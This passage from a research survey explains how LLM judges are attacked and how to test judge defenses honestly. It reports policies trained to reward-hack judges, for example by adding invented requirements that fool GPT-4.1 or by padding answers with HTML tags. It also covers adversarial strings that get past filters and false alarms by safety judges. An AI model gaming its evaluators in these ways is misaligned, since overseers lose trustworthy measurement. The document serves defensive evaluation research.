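The judge template already contained markers around the answer and a rule to give very low marks to text designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the template several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that is a newer version of Arena-Hard-Auto. In it, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The team trained a second Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers. The table includes two ordinary models for comparison, and its scores include the benchmark's correction for style.

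| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models in 2025. Without the style correction, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model compared. Its answers added requirements to the user's request and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which counted against the rival answer.

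This is a transferred attack, since neither policy had trained against GPT-4.1, and it transferred far better than the null model's text had. However, the policies based on the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, and the team tested only judges from 2025. The attack also depended on training the reasoning judges to imitate the large model's reasoning. Without that step, the policies fooled only their own judge.

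### Holding the policy back

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit reward hacking, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge at all of them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a better result on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. With no safeguard, the policy learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and HTML tags, while its true accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and so did the paper's own method, gradient regularization. The studies used different tasks and judges, so a penalty that works in one setting may fail in another.

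### Is training a better test than hand-made attacks?

Li and colleagues argue that a judge's weakness to gibberish produced by gradient-based search hardly matters for training, because no policy would ever write it. Training also exposes failures that nobody thought to test for, such as General-Verifier's invented results.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary tests doesn't reliably show how well it will hold up in training. Liu's 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but models trained with the larger judge scored much worse when gpt-oss-120b graded them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) similarly found that model-based judges of mathematics were more accurate than fixed rules on a set of existing answers, but easier to hack in training. Gupta and Joshi point out that a fixed test set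 doesn't include the new answers a policy produces as it changes. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger.

Hand-made attacks are still useful because training can miss text that fools the judge. When a run does not collapse, the policy may simply never have written such text, as with Omni-Judge. A different policy or a longer run might produce it. Liu's policies began to improve rapidly only after 700 steps or more, while the runs against the hardened Qwen3-30B ended after 500 much smaller steps. A leaderboard contestant can also submit text that no policy would write.

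Training also takes far more computation. One of Liu's longest runs took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, while AdvJudge-Zero's search takes less than an hour on one. Someone also has to know which answers are really good. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with hardened reward models beat those trained with an ordinary one, which suggests that hardening carries over to training. But the comparison relied on another LLM judge to decide which answers were better, and Liu's results show that a policy can learn to fool a judge that wasn't used in its training.

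Lyu's results support combining tests of the judge on hand-made patterns with sampling from the policy. The judge's false-positive rates on those patterns distinguished the ones that took hold from the ones that didn't almost as well as exposure did (0.94 against 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sampling the policy was needed to predict which pattern would spread first. The combination works only for patterns that someone has already thought of, and Lyu's team had planted theirs. For a judge that will supply rewards, a collapse in training directly proves a weakness, whereas a clean run gives another lower bound on the judge's worst-case error.

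## What does an honest test of a judge defense require?

When an attack on a judge fails, a better one might still succeed. A tester can't remove this doubt, but can reduce it by trying hard to break the defense and reporting how hard they tried. For example, an operator might run a leaderboard with 805 tasks, as AlpacaEval does, and protect the judge with a filter that rejects suspicious answers and a template that warns about manipulation. The operator wants to know whether these defenses work.

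### State the claim first

Before the attacks begin, the operator should write down a threat model and a claim, so that a successful attack can't later be declared out of scope. The threat model might be an entrant who knows the template and the filter, can submit any text, and can send 100,000 queries to a private copy of the judge. The claim might be that this entrant will gain no more than two points of win rate. An experiment could prove that claim wrong, as Carlini and colleagues require of any claim about a defense.

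The threat model can limit what attackers know, what they can change and what resources they have, but it should not restrict which methods they use. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. The operator could reasonably assume a limit on submissions if the leaderboard enforces one, but not that entrants will avoid random search.

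### Hand over the code

Testers need the code because written descriptions leave out details that matter. Tramèr and colleagues found an example in an image detector that counts how many steps an attack needs to change a picture's label. Its designers had tested two versions of a standard attack whose success rates usually differ by a few points at most, but the rates were 8.5% and more than 32%. Because of this gap, Tramèr's team checked the code and found that the attack program lacked a standard step that evens out the size of each change. The detector used the same program to count steps, and the designers' paper had not mentioned the missing step.

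Access to the code also saves time. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that tested the 2018 ICLR defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. They ask designers to release the exact model tested and a single command that runs the whole defense on one input. For a judge, the release should also include the template, the filter's threshold, the version of any commercial model and the rule that turns the judge's reply into a verdict.

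### Aim at the defense's own mechanism

The tester then works out how the defense is meant to stop an attack and looks for text that gets around it. The table gives a starting point for each family of defense.

| Defense | What the attack has to do |
|---|---|
| Filter | Search only among texts that pass, using the filter's score if it is available |
| Prompt wording | Rewrite the attack to deal with the new sentence, then search again |
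| Secrecy | Tune the text on guesses or paraphrases of the hidden part |
| Random perturbation | Average the result over many random draws at each step |
| Committee | Score every text on every member |
| Training | Start with kinds of text that the training examples left out |

A standard set of attacks can't replace this work. Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. For example, a filter that rejects one exact text stops an attack that relies on that text. They therefore treat tests with earlier attacks, even adaptive ones, only as a sanity check.

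The search for an attack also has to maximize a quantity that determines whether the attack succeeds. Suppose a committee of five judges accepts an answer if at least three of them score it 6 or higher. One attack text scores 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5, and another scores 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1. A search for the highest average would keep the first text, which averages 7 but wins only two votes, and discard the second, which averages 4 but wins three. The search should maximize the third-highest score.

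Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of mistake in the test of an image defense they had expected to withstand attack. The defense has a separate detector for each category of picture, and an attack only has to fool the detector for the category the classifier chose. The designers' attack needlessly targeted the other detectors too. Correcting this lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

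### Attack everything at once

Before attacking the full system, the tester should attack the judge with no defense, then with the filter alone and with the warning alone. An attack that fails on the undefended judge probably needs fixing. Comparing the results also shows which defense is responsible for any improvement. Tramèr and colleagues studied an image defense that randomly hides parts of a picture and reconstructs them. When they removed this step, they still could not push the classifier's accuracy below 10%, so some of the robustness came from training on altered pictures.

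An honest test measures the attack success rate against the complete system, which can't be worked out from separate tests of the filter and the judge. An attacker with access to the whole system can look for texts that get past both. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search each filter's decision and confidence score, it produced requests that looked like routine office procedures. Combining several filters did not stop their attacks either.

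### Raise the budget until success levels off

The tester should plot the success rate against the number of queries and continue until the curve flattens. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, most searches leveled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 permitted queries, and successful searches often needed far fewer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the difficulty of the attack, but they show that Spotlighting barely slowed the attacker.

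A flat curve may mean only that one search is stuck, as the attack on DataSentinel seemed to be before it suddenly improved. The tester should start several searches from different texts and double the budget once more after the curve appears to flatten.

### Include human testers

Nasr and colleagues advise designers, who know their own defense best, to spend some time attacking it by hand and to give outside testers its full details. Participants in the researchers' own competition didn't have these details or even know whether the system they were attacking had a defense, so they might have needed fewer attempts if they had been informed.

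The competition's prizes encouraged people to continue after their first success. The shortest successful text on each challenge earned $200, and anyone could take over the prize by finding a shorter one. The leaderboard operator could copy this scheme by showing testers the judge's scores and rewarding the constant answer with the highest win rate.

### Many strings instead of one

Suppose testing produces 100 attack strings, each of which changes 3% of the judge's correct rejections into acceptances. An attacker who must choose one string for all tasks succeeds 3% of the time. An attacker who can try every string on every task needs only one of them to work. If the strings succeed independently, the share of tasks on which at least one works is

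1 − (1 − p)^K = 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

Here p is the success rate of one string and K is the number of strings. Researchers call this an any-of-K rate.

In practice, strings may succeed on the same tasks. If all 100 worked on the same 3% of tasks, the any-of-K rate would also be 3%. If they formed ten independent groups of ten, and all the strings within a group worked on the same tasks, the rate would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

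In the AdvJudge-Zero study by Li and colleagues, a single string had a median success rate of 30.3% against the general-purpose judges, while the any-of-K rate for the full pool was above 90% in most tests.

A test report should give the success rate of the best single string, the any-of-K rate, and the value of K. The single-string rate applies to a null model. The any-of-K rate is more relevant if entrants can resubmit answers and keep the best grade. Comparing two defenses by their any-of-K rates is fair only if K is the same for both.

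### What zero successes can show

If an attack succeeds with probability u on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − u)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on u:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this upper limit is close to 3/n. Zero successes in 50 attempts gives an upper limit of 5.8%, and zero in 807 gives 0.37%. These are the numbers of attempts in Li and colleagues' repeat searches against their hardened versions of Omni-Judge and Qwen3-30B.

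Both limits apply only to the attack the team ran. When the team tried 3,954 strings found on other models against the better version of Omni-Judge, for 12.3% of questions at least one string worked. This does not contradict the 5.8% limit, because the attack was different and because 12.3% is a share of questions, while 5.8% is a share of attempts.

Even against the same attack, a low upper bound on the success rate per attempt offers little protection from someone who can try many times. At a success rate of 5.8%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 99.7%. At 0.37%, it is still 31%. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1%, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

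### Grade ordinary answers under the same settings

If the operator's filter rejects 2% of honest answers, an honest model with 805 answers would have about 16 rejected. If each rejection counts as a loss, a model with a 50% win rate would drop to 49%. The number of rejections would also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about four. Two equally good models might have 12 and 20 rejections, which would separate their win rates by half a percentage point.

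The penalty for a rejection matters too. If the operator disqualified any entry with a rejected answer, an honest model would have about one chance in 12 million of passing (0.98^805). With a limit of 40 rejections, an honest model would almost never be disqualified by chance. A null model that the filter recognizes would still be disqualified, since all 805 of its answers are the same. But a cheat could add attack text to 20 answers and usually stay below the limit, gaining up to 2.5 points.

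These calculations assume that the filter wrongly rejects answers at the same rate for every honest model. If it often mistakes code for an attack, a model that answers with a lot of code might have 6% of its answers rejected, or about 48, and the limit would disqualify an honest entrant. The operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for different kinds of task.

The tests on honest answers and on attacks must use the same filter threshold, template and number of repeated gradings. Otherwise the operator could report a low false-alarm rate from a lenient filter and a low attack success rate from a strict one, even if no single version achieves both. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the two rates against each other for a range of thresholds.

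The warning in the template can make the judge's verdicts less accurate without rejecting anything, so the operator also needs to measure how well the judge agrees with humans, both with and without the warning. Without such checks, a defense can look much better than it is, as SmoothLLM did until Zheng and colleagues tested it on genuine answers.

### Score attacks with worthless answers

The simplest way to measure an attack is to use answers that can't deserve a high grade, such as a constant answer that ignores the task or a good answer to a different question. If the judge prefers either to a competent answer, the attack has succeeded, and testers don't need a second judge to confirm it.

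For tasks with a right answer, the tester can give the judge answers known to be wrong and report its false-positive rate, which leaves out the judge's ordinary mistakes.

The attack text must not make the answer correct. In Li and colleagues' search on the undefended Omni-Judge, most of the accepted strings did make it correct. A program can find most such cases by searching the attack text for the reference answer, and a person can check the rest.

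### When a judge has to score the attack

Success is harder to measure for some attacks. Researchers usually use a safety judge, a model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless, to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. An attack can then appear successful because the judge made a mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, compares safety judges with human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four models, using 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. They used a judge called StrongREJECT to select replies that it flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 replies themselves and used a labeling service for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the service's labels, they agreed with 95%.

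People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies StrongREJECT selected harmful, so nearly four out of five were false alarms. The paper gives the correct counts but swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labeled replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy depended on the attack and the model that wrote the replies. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without disguise, HarmBench's own judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper gives the four judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

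Changing the judges' thresholds did not help much. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, one judge's score for ranking harmful replies above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The title exaggerates how unreliable these judges are in general. StrongREJECT had already rated every labeled reply as harmful, so the test left out obvious refusals, which are easier to classify. The study also covers only safety judges, not judges of answer quality. Its results matter for any test in which a judge decides whether an attack worked.

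The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 replies. Testers usually count the attack as a success if the judge flags any of them, so the chance that a false alarm produces a success grows with the number of replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterward.

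The correction gives a rough estimate by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and the precision is 30%, the corrected rate is 24%. At that precision, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of three independent flagged replies to the same request is harmful. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success.

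Adding more judges was not a reliable solution. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. Even on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy was only 70%.

Testers who have to use a judge should have people label a random sample of both the successes and the failures it reports. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which protects against false successes but not against successful attacks wrongly marked as failures.

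### Let others attack it

After testing the defense, the operator should release it so others can try to break it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defense, only one retested earlier defenses. They argue that independent retests would be worthwhile even if every designer followed all their advice, because mistakes in an attack are hard to notice.

If someone later finds a stronger attack, the defense's accuracy under that attack should replace the original figure. For example, if a defense's designers reported 99% accuracy under attack and a retest with a stronger attack measured 80%, later comparisons should use 80%. Releasing the defense helps cheaters as well as testers, so the operator could give it to outside testers before relying on it for the public leaderboard.

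### Deciding when to stop

One objection to adaptive testing is that it has no natural end. No experiment can prove a defense robust, because another week of work might always produce a better attack.

Testers can still give reasons for stopping. After lowering the accuracy of the image defense with separate detectors to 11%, Tramèr and colleagues judged that a much stronger attack was unlikely. The defense was simple and showed no sign of obscuring its gradients, and its detectors behaved like those of other robust models. Their attack was also simple, which made mistakes less likely. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still invited readers to try to lower the accuracy further.

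The operator can stop testing when several searches have leveled off, the attack works on the undefended judge, and human testers have stopped finding new kinds of attack. The published claim should include the budget, so readers know how much effort the defense withstood.

### What a small group can afford

Critics also object that thorough tests cost too much for small research groups, and some tests do. Nasr and colleagues' competition had $20,000 in prizes, and their reinforcement-learning attack used 32 sessions of five attempts per case in each round of training. Training a policy against a judge to test it can cost far more.

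A useful first test takes much less computation. Twenty handwritten texts on 100 tasks require 2,000 judgments. Three searches as long as the one behind the null model on AlpacaEval require 11,520, and grading 805 ordinary answers with and without the defense requires 1,610. The total is 15,130 judgments, about as many as it takes to grade 19 models on AlpacaEval. The tester's time may cost more than the computation, but releasing code saves time too. Strong attacks don't have to be elaborate, either. The ones that Tramèr and colleagues used were simpler than those in the original tests.

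A group with a small budget can still publish an honest result if it limits its claim to the attacks it ran. It should not call the defense robust to adaptive attacks just because a few short searches failed to break it.

### Stopping careless cheats

A defense may be useful even if it doesn't stop every attacker, since many cheats are likely to copy a published attack. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers as one part of a larger defense. For example, a check for duplicate answers takes almost no work and would catch the original null model.

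But this benefit has to outweigh the harm to honest entrants. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are rare and do little damage, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable. A filter that lowers every honest model's win rate by a point could do more harm than an occasional careless cheat whom a person would notice anyway.

Protection against careless cheats may also be short-lived. Once a skilled attacker publishes a text that passes the filter, anyone can copy it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 tests only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and later regretted not making this clear. An operator can reasonably use a partial defense, but should describe it as stopping known attacks and retest it whenever someone publishes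 a new attack.
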